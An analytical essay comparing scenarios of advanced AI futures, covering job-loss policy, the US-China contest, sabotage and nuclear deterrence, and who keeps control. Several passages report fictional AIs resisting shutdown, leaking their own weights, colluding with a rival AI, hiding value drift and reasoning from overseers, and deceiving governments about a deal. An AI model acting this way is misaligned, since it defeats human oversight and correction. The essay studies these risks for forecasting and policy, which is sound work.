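American politicians in Dean's story respond to job losses with small measures. In 2029 the administration restricts some AI companions and media platforms and gives companies incentives not to replace workers with AI. It also removes other regulations that AI companies dislike. During the 2032 campaign, President JD Vance makes it harder to fire workers and replace them with AI. His Democratic opponent wants to tax AI products heavily and pay everyone a basic income. Vance's late measures win over enough voters who dislike AI to get him re-elected.

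The evidence from 2026 suggests that a law against dismissals would miss most of the problem. It would do nothing for graduates whom nobody hires, and it might make employers more reluctant to hire them, because dismissing them later would be harder. Politicians could still plausibly pass such a law, since it costs the government almost nothing and protects people who already vote.

The usefulness of other proposals depends on how much work is left for people. The Carnegie Endowment recommends trying out wage insurance, which pays workers part of the difference when they have to take lower-paid jobs. That would help in Dean's 2028, when many of the people dismissed because of AI have found worse jobs, but it would be nearly useless in *Plan A*'s 2036. The same goes for retraining, the policy that economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey liked best. About 72% of them supported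 it, but they expected it to raise labor force participation by only one percentage point and saw a 10% chance that the government would adopt it.

The public supports larger measures more than economists do. In the same survey, 57% of the public supported guaranteeing everyone a job, compared with 14% of economists, and 48% supported a basic income, compared with 37% of economists. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, sides with the public on jobs. According to Irwin and Brown, he argues that the government should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments, and should use some of the gains from AI to pay for work in caregiving, education and public services.

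In *Plan A*, people receive cash through a citizen's dividend. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. At today's US population, even the starting amount would cost about $8.5 trillion a year, more than a quarter of US output in 2025. The dividend is affordable only because *Plan A* assumes that the economy grows by more than 80% a year. If the economy grew only as fast as it does in Dean's story, a president who promised the same dividend would need enormous tax increases to pay for it.

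Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examined how different combinations of job losses, growth and inequality would affect the federal budget, and concluded that policies that work across many scenarios would be especially valuable. Few such policies are ready. Brookings reports that ideas for dealing with AI job losses multiplied only in 2026, and it finds some of the more promising ones in the states, including a right to retraining. One policy that would work across scenarios is a payment that grew automatically as the share of people in work fell. Congress could pass it without first deciding which outcome is more likely, because it would cost little if Sperling's full employment came about and a great deal if *Plan A* were right about jobs.

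### Whether job losses would slow AI itself

None of these policies limits how capable a company can make its AI models. In Dean's story, the leading company uses only 5% of its chips for its own research in 2032. If a law kept AI out of many workplaces, the company would lose revenue and buy fewer chips later, but it could immediately use its idle chips for research.

How much such a law would slow AI depends on which of Dean's branches came true. In the fast branch, superintelligence follows within months, so rules about offices would hardly matter. In the slow branch, AIs improve by working alongside people, so a law that kept them out of jobs would also stop them from learning. Unless China did the same, the law would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, and the American government would have to accept that.

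The election also comes too late in his story. Americans vote in November 2032, and AI automates all coding at the leading company in January 2033, the month the next presidential term begins. In the fast branch, a president elected to stop AI would have until the end of the summer to do it.

*Plan A* avoids this problem by making AI the dominant issue in the election four years earlier, before most of the jobs have gone. Its government acts mainly out of fear of losing control, after several frightening advances in what AI can do. Public alarm makes a bold plan popular, and the president uses the opportunity to negotiate with China.

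A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that alarm would lead there. The reader says politicians treat AI and China as separate issues and would connect them only if they already believed in a race to superintelligence. This seems right about job losses in particular. A voter who has lost a job to AI has an obvious reason to want a tax, a payment or a ban, and much less reason to think about inspectors in Chinese data centers. Negotiators would have a hard time convincing someone who simply wants American companies to stop that they can't safely do so alone.

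Unemployment could still help slow AI down indirectly. AI companies now have a strong argument that limits on AI would reduce the country's growth and employment. If voters came to blame AI for their children's unemployment, that argument would be much less persuasive, and a president who wanted a treaty for other reasons would face less opposition at home. Dean lists this among the questions he is least sure about.

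Draft laws will give an early indication of whether anger about jobs has begun to affect AI development. Limits on training runs, on computing power for research or on new data centers would show that it had. Bills that restrict dismissals or pay for retraining would fit Dean's story, even if they passed by large majorities. A tax on computing power could fit either case, depending on whether Congress set it to raise money or to discourage use. In the survey, 46% of economists opposed that tax, a larger share than supported most of the alternatives.

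## How the contest between the United States and China might end

The branches of the story Dean posted as romeo have different winners. The United States reaches superintelligence first if takeoff is fast, because it starts with more chips. China gets there first if takeoff is slow, because it has time to catch up and to use its larger numbers of robots and researchers. A slow takeoff also leaves more time to learn how to control AI. In the story, China learns to do this and the American company doesn't, but Dean says he doesn't think China is inherently more likely to succeed.

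### Why takeoff speed might pick the winner

Dean's claim has five premises, and the evidence gives strong support only to the first two.

| Premise | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| The United States has more computing power when takeoff starts | Strong support, since Huawei's output in 2026 is about 4% of Nvidia's |
| A takeoff of a few months is too short for China to catch up | Strong support, since chip factories take years to build |
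| A takeoff of two or three years is long enough | Weak support, since Chinese EUV machines will probably arrive in the late 2030s |
| More robots help China pull ahead | They could speed up factory building, but they can't replace missing lithography machines |
| More researchers help China pull ahead | They help somewhat, but experiments still need chips |

China also needs more than a slow takeoff to catch up. In Dean's story, China does most of its catching up before takeoff begins. By his growth figures, the United States and its allies are making only about 30% more computing power than China when AI automates coding in January 2033. The slow takeoff just gives China time to close the rest of the gap.

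A slow takeoff that started earlier would help China much less. If AI automated coding in 2028 and superintelligence took another five years, it would arrive in 2033. Huawei would still be making only about a quarter as much computing power as Nvidia that year, even if it closed the gap as fast as China does in Dean's story. China's chances therefore depend at least as much on a long timeline as on a slow takeoff.

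Dean gives China five times as many AI researchers as the United States, or twice as many after adjusting for quality. If the AI Futures Project's estimate of the effect of extra talent holds at this smaller scale, doubling the talent would speed up progress by about 40%. That speedup could decide a contest between countries with similar numbers of chips, but it probably wouldn't make up for having a quarter as many chips.

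Robots affect the contest less directly. Dean now expects China to have four to ten times as many as the United States. But in the slow branch, AI gets better at choosing experiments by working alongside researchers at AI companies, and it learns little about that from robots on building sites.

### From a summit to a surrender

In late 2033, AI that learns on the job is all over the news, and both governments realize the contest may be nearing its end. They hold a summit and agree to limit military AI that acts without human approval, along with some uses of AI in biology and chemistry. Both then secretly break the agreement, and each knows from its spies that the other is cheating. Dean calls this "a very stupid situation". Better inspections alone wouldn't have saved the deal, because the two countries had no agreed way to punish cheating.

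By late 2034 the American government thinks it is losing. The two countries have been quietly sabotaging each other's AI projects for some time, and the United States now takes bigger risks. Its cyberattacks succeed for a few months before China discovers many of them. China responds by blockading Taiwan and using its spies, who have infiltrated the American AI industry much more deeply than American spies have infiltrated China's.

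The blockade cuts the supply of new AI chips to American companies by 40%, even though much of the production has already moved to the United States. But its effect builds slowly, because the companies keep the chips they already have. If their stock had been growing 1.6-fold a year, in line with allied chip production in the story, a six-month blockade would leave them with only about 8% fewer chips than they would have had without it. The blockade is therefore a small part of why America loses.

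China fully automates AI research around this time, while the best American AIs still have slightly worse research taste than the best humans. China also has more AIs working on research, so its small lead grows. By April 2035 its AIs are far better researchers than any human, and in June it has a superintelligence that is very cheap to run. The United States is four months behind. It attacks China's data centers from inside the country but fails to stop the training run.

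In the slow branch, China then gives the superintelligence control of nearly a billion robots, and the robot population and China's computing power begin to double every month. The superintelligence also sabotages American training runs. When Washington threatens missile strikes, China doesn't back down, because its nationwide air defenses can now stop even intercontinental missiles. The United States surrenders before the end of 2035.

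Once output doubles every month, a four-month lead means 16 times as much output. Until then, Chinese chip output had doubled about once a year, and at that rate the same lead would mean only about 26% more. China's victory therefore depends more on how fast a superintelligence can build things than on China's two years of catching up.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could prevent this kind of war. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed the idea in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disrupt the project, starting with mild measures and escalating if the work continued. Since every government would expect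 this, none would gain much by racing.

MAIM relies on the threat of stopping an AI project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. They argue that it can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because a company that expects to lose its training run has less reason to start one.

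Hendrycks and Khoja answer several critiques, including *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two countries' models are probably only months apart. In another, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a country that gives up its AI project loses it just as surely as one whose rivals destroy it, so the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down.

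MAIM also requires governments to know how advanced their rivals' AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues this is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to act when AI starts doing AI research entirely by itself. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

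In both of Dean's branches, the United States leads China by about half a year or a little more. In the slow branch, the United States uses that time and still fails. In the fast branch, China's spies have the leading company's code, but China makes no serious attempt to stop the project, and Dean doesn't explain why. A nuclear-armed government that expected to lose permanently would probably do more, so the fast branch may understate the risk of war.

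*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives some reasons why a government might not attack a rival over its AI research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion could frighten leaders just as much.

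Two of the same authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), raise another problem with MAIM in *Against racing to AGI*. They warn that if companies protect their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes will be the only threat left. Dean's war follows roughly this course, from cyberattacks to physical attacks to threats of missile strikes. It shows how MAIM could go wrong, in that the United States escalates because it is losing, not because China has crossed an agreed line. But it isn't a fair test of MAIM, because his two governments never agree on what would justify sabotage.

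RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against some kinds of protection because a rival might take them as a sign that a country is preparing to race. The two sides disagree partly about whether a frightened government is more likely to attack a project it can still stop or one it may soon be unable to stop.

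### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

China wins in the slow branch only because its missile defenses make the American nuclear arsenal useless. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country's ability to strike back after an attack. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that this ability will probably survive advances in AI.

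An attacker would have to be almost certain of stopping every nuclear weapon at once, and it couldn't rehearse the attack. Even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. A defender with worse AI could still protect its weapons, because many of the ways to do so are simple and cheap. Missile defense is especially hard. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. In Dean's scenario, China builds a far better system in about six months.

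Winter-Levy also doubts that economic strength would be enough. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have had little success in forcing it to give way on anything it cares about. He thinks the outcome of a contest between nuclear powers depends less on who is stronger than on who is willing to run the greater risk.

A reader of Dean's post goes further, arguing that even perfect missile defense wouldn't give China victory. The United States would still have superhuman AIs, though worse than China's, and could use them to design other weapons that are cheap and hard to stop. China would need a defense against all of them. The reader therefore expects a standoff in which each country has to respect the other's sphere of influence. In 1994, for example, the United States decided not to attack North Korea's nuclear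 facilities because North Korea could have destroyed much of Seoul with ordinary artillery. That decision gave North Korea time to build nuclear weapons.

A large AI lead could make defense cheaper than attack. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The defender can't win that competition. But if AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, building more interceptors makes sense. The country that is behind in AI could expand its arsenal, but it would pay more for each new weapon than its rival would pay to counter it.

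Pimpale's example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but he expects AI to make military hardware only about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. In the example, that would make an interceptor just as cheap as a missile. Dean's robots might make up the difference, since Pimpale doesn't assume any progress in robotics. But cheap interceptors don't answer the reader's point about weapons that aren't missiles.

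Speed may support Dean's position better than cost does. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether one country turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than the other can adapt. Large construction projects are visible, so they usually give a rival some warning. But if China's industrial capacity doubled every month, a warning wouldn't be much use to a government that takes years to buy new equipment.

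Experts also disagree about whether any of this reasoning applies to a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and compare people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

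How certain a leader would need to be also depends on what is at stake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the point at which a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile:

Value of victory = (up-front cost + chance of failure × damage if it fails) ÷ chance of success

If the up-front losses are small, a leader with a 50% chance of success should strike only if the gain from victory is at least as large as the loss from a failed attack. At 90%, the gain needs to be only a ninth as large as the loss, so a leader who cared enough about winning might not wait for near certainty.

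In an ordinary nuclear standoff, a country that waits is fairly safe. The same paper argues that an AI race is more dangerous because whoever comes second loses almost everything. That argument assumes the winner will dominate completely, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt. Leaders might still expect such dominance, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that fear of it could lead to war even if it turned out to be impossible.

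The American surrender is the weakest step in Dean's slow branch. Washington would have to give up because of a defense that had never faced a full-scale attack, and Beijing would have to trust that defense enough to risk its own cities. If either government seriously doubted the defense, a standoff would be more likely.

### What Beijing wants

These scenarios and strategies were written mainly by Westerners, who know much more about American companies than about Chinese leaders. Dean advises scenario writers to think mostly about companies when writing about the United States and, unless they know China well, mostly about the leadership when writing about China. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American analysts do, but they don't quote any Chinese analysts.

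Western writers offer differing evidence about China's aims for AI. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. Anthropic says that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with American forces and eventually surpass them. It also says that the Chinese government puts a high priority on spreading AI through the economy, including in robots. These accounts are compatible, since a government can want AI in its army and factories without trying to be the first to build a superintelligence.

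Beijing may also misread what American companies are doing. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as a sign of American state power. If Chinese leaders still think this way, they might see a company's training run as a government project even if Washington was barely involved.

Chinese strategists' writing would be better evidence than any of this, especially writing about what China should do if the United States reached superintelligence first. Budgets would also help. Heavy spending on robots and AI services would fit a plan to strengthen the economy, while a secret national project with most of the country's best chips would suggest a race.

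### Four possible endings

| Ending | What it requires | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| American victory | Superintelligence arrives while the United States still has far more chips | Dean doesn't explain how the United States overcomes China's nuclear weapons |
| Chinese victory | A late, slow takeoff, rapid progress on chips and a working missile defense | Chinese chips will probably take longer, and nobody can fully test the defense |
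| Standoff | Each country keeps weapons that the other can't stop | Fear of a sudden breakthrough could lead to war |
| Agreement | Both countries prefer a deal to a race, and cheating has a price | The country in the lead may see little reason to sign |

An American lead is more likely than a Chinese one until at least the mid-2030s, because of chips, but a lead would not by itself settle the contest. Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead, says the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line where one country wins for good. It expects a continuing contest that also depends on how quickly each country puts AI to use. Unless takeoff is very sudden, a standoff looks more likely than either country's surrender.

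A standoff could still be dangerous. Winter-Levy expects countries that feel less secure to build more weapons and perhaps let lower-ranking officers launch them, which would make accidents more likely.

Anthropic and Pimpale disagree about whether a large American lead would make an agreement easier. Anthropic thinks it would, because two countries that are nearly level feel more pressure to skimp on safety. Pimpale thinks a country that is well ahead has no reason to sign a treaty that benefits only its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model two states that each choose whether to race or pause. The leader may be able to pause because of its lead, while the country behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

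One possible result in that model is a "safe loss", in which the losing country remains safe. A government that expected this would have much less reason to start a war. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could try to offer such an assurance by promising not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival. But even if breaking the promise would badly hurt the United States today, it might do little harm once AI had made the country vastly richer and stronger, and the next president might not want to keep it. They think the promise could still help if China already doubted that AI would make the United States so powerful, because China would then need less reassurance.

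## Who or what controls the long-run future

A government's promise not to threaten other countries with its AI is worthless if the government no longer controls that AI. Even an obedient superintelligence could leave very few people in charge. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that human labor will soon lose its value and that whoever can pay for the most computing power will have the best thinking. The scenarios' endings differ in whether people keep control of AI and in how many people share that control.

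### A love of humans that doesn't last

In the fast branch of the story Dean posted as romeo, people lose control completely. The American company has two misaligned models, and the newer one is secretly loyal to the older one. Staff find a lot of evidence that something is wrong, but they still get useful research out of both. They don't let the newer model train its successor directly, but they use its research on how to make that successor love humans. The company then starts training the successor, because it fears that its rivals have found or stolen the same algorithms and has convinced itself that its method will work.

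The method partly works, and the new AI loves people roughly as a child loves toys. It abolishes death and transforms the Earth within months, then gets bored. Most of what it values has nothing to do with people, so it sends out probes that turn planets and galaxies into a material for running simulations it enjoys. About a century later it does the same to the solar system, wiping out humanity.

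Kokotajlo told Dean he didn't really believe this. The story doesn't explain why an AI would grow up as a person does, get bored, or eventually destroy the Earth.

He suggested another route to a similar ending. An AI that learns from very little data might also have unstable goals, because a few experiences could change it permanently. Its goals might even depend on the order in which it read some philosophy books and which respected people approved of them. The AIs would also have their own organizations and culture, in which ideas spread because they are catchy. After a subjective century, which would take less than a calendar year, their values might bear little resemblance to the ones they started with. Partway through, the AIs would realize what was happening and decide not to tell anyone.

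Kokotajlo's version is more convincing because it doesn't depend on an analogy with childhood. Researchers could also test part of it on weaker systems by giving identical copies the same texts in different orders and seeing whether their values diverge. But if the AIs hid the change, as they do in his version, asking them about their values wouldn't reveal it.

### China keeps control

In Dean's slow branch, China wins a war against the United States and keeps control of its superintelligence. The AI then proposes a future that it thinks fits its makers' values. China settles space and gives the rest of the world a share of the galaxies, which is 5% in Dean's summary but 10% in his full text. China's worlds follow Confucian and Daoist ideas, with a cult of personality around the leader. Most people live freely, and AI police enforce a few rules, such as a ban on building a rival superintelligence.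 Earth becomes a museum. Americans whom the AI judges to have acted recklessly before the victory get about one solar system instead of a share of the galaxies.

Even the smaller share comes to more than a galaxy per person, so the losers are very rich. But they had no part in making the rules and cannot change them.

Kokotajlo thinks this ending is plausible and perhaps the most likely one if China wins, but he is "quite worried about much worse outcomes". Dean agrees that much worse outcomes are possible but doubts that they are likely, because he thinks they would require something like leaders who value suffering for its own sake.

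That argument deals with only one of the reasons rulers have often been cruel. Some wanted to stay in power, and Dean has a good answer to this, which is that leaders nobody can overthrow don't need to frighten anyone. But others believed their victims deserved it, and he has no answer to that. An AI that faithfully served a leader's values would also serve his grudges and mistaken beliefs, and nobody else could overrule him.

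This would be just as true of an American president or chief executive. Dean's story has no ending in which an American victor keeps control of its AI, so it doesn't describe what such a victor would do.

### Spreading power out first

*AI 2040: Plan A* is designed to prevent anyone from winning outright. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes spreading power across more companies and countries as one of the plan's main aims. In a July interview published by 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that if companies publish their research and nobody starts an intelligence explosion, others can catch up. In his account, many companies sell equally good AIs by the mid-2030s, with public information about how they were trained. No single company has an army of AIs that it could use to manipulate elections.

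Kokotajlo sees the danger of dictatorship at home as a big difference between AI and nuclear weapons. He argues that a president can't use missiles to become a dictator, but a superintelligence would be very good at domestic political struggles.

In *Introducing Plan A*, people hand the "sovereignty layer" of government to AIs around 2040, once they are very sure the AIs are aligned. People still make everyday policy, but the AIs have the final say on a few matters that could end in catastrophe. If someone attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch, for example, the AIs refuse. The AIs start an intelligence explosion soon afterwards, though Alexander says it comes so soon only to keep the story moving. He thinks people should let the AIs wait until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

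The handover is in tension with Plan A's main aim of spreading power out, because after a decade of doing so, people give the most important part of that power to AIs they can't overrule. Each country may also give its AIs its own values. An AI that blocks coups protects voters in a democracy, but in a dictatorship it could keep the dictator in power. Plan A might stop any one country from ruling the world but also make every existing government permanent.

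AI 2040's authors moved the division of space into an epilogue because they worried that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the epilogue turns wealth differences from before advanced AI into permanent property rights over space. The critic argues that poor people today can hope to earn their way up, but will lose that hope once their work has no value. Even so, the critic considers Plan A's future better than at least 95% of the outcomes they expect.

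Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued about beliefs as well as wealth. One expected religious people to ask their AIs to keep them faithful forever, and expected others to copy them. Another replied that few settlers would stay the same for thousands of years, and that agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than fighting over religion. A member of the team said AIs should mostly solve such problems, but acknowledged that it might be very hard to make AIs good enough at philosophy, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

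Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying decisions about space and making any new global institutions explicitly temporary. That would give people time to notice mistakes, but someone would still have to be strong enough to enforce the delay.

### Three AIs divide the universe

AIs may do the bargaining instead of people. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) changes the *AI 2027* scenario in two main ways: OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and its misaligned model, Agent-4, resists being shut down.

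Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and forms an alliance with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. When the president orders Agent-4 shut down, it publishes its weights and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen start using it. By December 2027 the two misaligned AIs control many weapons, but they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over. A third AI, Elara-3, is loyal to the United States and will soon overtake them.

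The Chinese AI, Agent-4 and Elara-3 make a deal. The Chinese AI gets half of space and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3 looks after Earth and the last quarter of space on behalf of the United States and its allies. Each misaligned AI would break the deal as soon as it could win alone, so the three design a more powerful AI to enforce it. The White House knows about the deal, but the other governments think they are signing an arms control treaty. Elara-3 later helps to overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes.

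Kokotajlo found the story a little too fast and too optimistic, although similar events often happen in his team's war games. He also conceded that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* had a flaw, because a model as capable as Agent-4 would probably resist being shut down.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes an ending in which people lose influence a little at a time, with no decisive victory, even if AI never improves suddenly and no AI plots against them.

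Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't work without people. Pay for work makes up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers who will follow orders and officials to run things. States that live on oil money need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and staffed the police, any state could end up like that.

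Humans could lose control of the long-run future to AI without anyone wanting that. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. Both therefore have a reason to hand AI a little more control. Aligning each AI with its owner's wishes doesn't solve the problem, because the owners still have to compete.

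In the milder version, people stay rich but gradually lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even as the economy booms.

Some remedies, such as taxing AI to pay everyone an income, only move the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Plan A's citizen's dividend has this weakness. The plan's aligned AIs might protect the payments after 2040, but until then people would have to rely on voting and on governments keeping their word.

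In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in such accounts hardly fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America has demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens now are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more strongly and China controls companies more tightly. Fear of superintelligence might even cause what he calls a social singularity, an upheaval that changes the course of AI before superintelligence exists.

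Jedlička's criticism is strongest for the early stages. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI-run police to predict and stop it. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that people could lose control permanently even while living in peace with AI. Protest works best when protesters can withhold something others need, so people could resist effectively for years and still lose that leverage once AI can do their work.

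### Which endings people could undo

By the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered if they have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way of getting it back.

| Ending | Who holds power, and how they got it | What happens to everyone else | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's fast branch | A superintelligence that one company trained under pressure from rivals | They live well for about a century, then die | No |
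| Dean's slow branch | China's leaders, whose AI wins a war | They are rich but don't make the rules | Only if those leaders agree |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Many governments and companies, under a treaty, with AIs later taking the final say on the gravest matters | They are rich and keep their present political rights | Yes until about 2040, then perhaps only with the AIs' consent |
| Veld | Three AIs, which bargain under threat of war | They keep Earth and a quarter of space | No |
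| Gradual disempowerment | AI-run companies and states that stopped needing people | They range from comfortable to destitute | Yes at first, but less and less |

The scenario writers are least confident about these endings. Dean found his ending the hardest part to write and had no good method to recommend. He could extend trends such as revenue for the years up to 2032, and readers can check those projections against events. But no trend shows what an AI that doesn't exist yet will value, or what a few leaders will do with unlimited power.

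Veld had similar trouble. He tried an ending without the enforcing AI, and another in which its treaty served many countries, but neither worked. He ended up close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and couldn't tell whether this reflected something real or his own lack of imagination. He also thought the deal could plausibly collapse into world war, but he let it hold largely because that was easier to model. The reasons why someone gains or loses control in these stories therefore deserve more attention than the exact shares of space, which are not useful as forecasts.

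### Does a slow takeoff make AI easier to control?

Dean says people keep control in his slow branch because the slower takeoff gives them much more time to work out how. Going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about eight months in the fast branch and 29 months in the slow one, so the extra time is less than two years.

Most of the safety research that helps China predates the extra 21 months. The slow branch's AIs still use the same basic kind of neural network, so about a decade of earlier work applies to them. Researchers can detect when a model starts to scheme during training and steer it away. The American company in the fast branch has the same earlier research, but it switches to a new kind of AI within months. The outcome therefore seems to depend less on the extra 21 months than on whether old safety methods work on new AIs. Slower takeoff and usable old methods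 often go together, because a sudden discovery can both speed up takeoff and make old methods useless. But a slow takeoff could also include such a discovery.

In the last two months, China's research AIs design a new and much cheaper kind of superintelligence. They argue that it will be only a little smarter than they are, so their safety methods should still work. They explain everything to senior scientists and politicians, who have to judge the work of AIs far better at research than they are. If the AIs were lying, the slow branch could end as badly as the fast one.

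Kokotajlo gives better reasons for wanting more time. Luisa Rodriguez asked him why companies couldn't just fix problems as they appeared. He replied that a smart, misaligned AI might hide the problem until it was too late to fix. Companies would probably also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs. Safer methods might take longer too. He thinks all this would almost certainly take more than three months and probably more than a year.

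He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only people did the research. But a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might manage it in a few years, because they would do 100 billion years of human-speed thinking every year. On this view, the most valuable use of extra time is to produce the first AIs that people can trust to do the research.

Events in 2026 give this idea some support. OpenAI's agents already do a lot of its research, and Alexander describes current AIs as slightly misaligned but still easy to get useful work from. Companies could put much of that labor into safety well before superintelligence arrives. Kokotajlo still expects people won't solve the problem in time.

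### What could cancel the gain

Extra time helps less if AI becomes harder to understand. In both of Dean's branches, developers lose the ability to read their models' reasoning in 2028. The slow branch ends well only because other ways of inspecting models have matured by 2035. In reality, developers have already partly lost this ability with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about two years earlier than in Dean's scenario.

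Competition makes readable reasoning harder to keep. In Veld's scenario, the company behind Elara-3 at first avoids hidden reasoning because it makes bad behavior harder to catch. The company then falls behind despite having more computing power, and adopts hidden reasoning once it has better tools for looking inside the model. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes removing this competitive pressure as the basic purpose of Plan A's treaty.

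Without a deal, a slow takeoff can increase competitive pressure by giving rivals time to catch up. In the scenario where China leads, it can devote half its research effort to alignment for two months because it is about four months ahead. Chinese leaders might not have risked this if the United States had been only two weeks behind.

Veld points out that close competition has the benefit of making companies release powerful models earlier, so the public sees what can go wrong. In his story, four hospital patients die after an AI removes a safety check from some software. The developer then raises the share of its computing power that it devotes to safety from 4% to 9%, and Congress pays for more research. A slower takeoff would leave more time for warnings like this, but they reveal only the failures that AIs don't or can't hide.

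Extra years also give people more time to become dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and students to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it can. After ten years of that, fewer people might be able to check an AI's work or manage without it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will probably compete against teams of people and AIs before they compete against fully independent AIs. If those teams work better than people alone but their work no longer reflects human values, important decisions could drift away from what people want even while a person is nominally involved in each one.

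A slower takeoff probably makes a sudden loss of control less likely, if safety methods carry over from one generation of AI to the next. It does much less to prevent a gradual loss, and may make one more likely. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make and how much money they spend without supervision. If both rose steadily during a slow takeoff, people would be losing influence even if every AI still did what its owner asked.

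## Testing a strategy against several scenarios

Governments and AI companies have to choose policies before they know how fast takeoff will be or when China will make its own advanced chips. A policy that suits one future may be useless in another. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (x-risk means threats to humanity's survival) recommends comparing strategies across several plausible futures, because neither AI experts nor forecasting methods can predict AI reliably.

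AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a related method for testing one plan in depth. Anyone with a proposal should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If nobody can write one, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

### Finding the step that fails

Suppose an American AI company promises to stop development for six months if its best model seems to be plotting against its developers. This promise is specific enough to test. Many proposals are too vague to test, such as a call for "democratic" AI development that doesn't say who would build the AI or who would vote on what.

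The next step is to list the conditions the promise needs to work. The company has to notice the plotting, and six months has to be long enough to fix it. The company's nearest rival must be more than six months behind, and nobody can have stolen the model. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that does this for four scenarios, and says their favorite strategy depends on the fewest conditions. Counting conditions helps, but how likely each one is also matters. If the conditions are independent, a plan with two conditions that are each 30% likely will work 9% of the time, while a plan with four that are each 80% likely will work 41% of the time.

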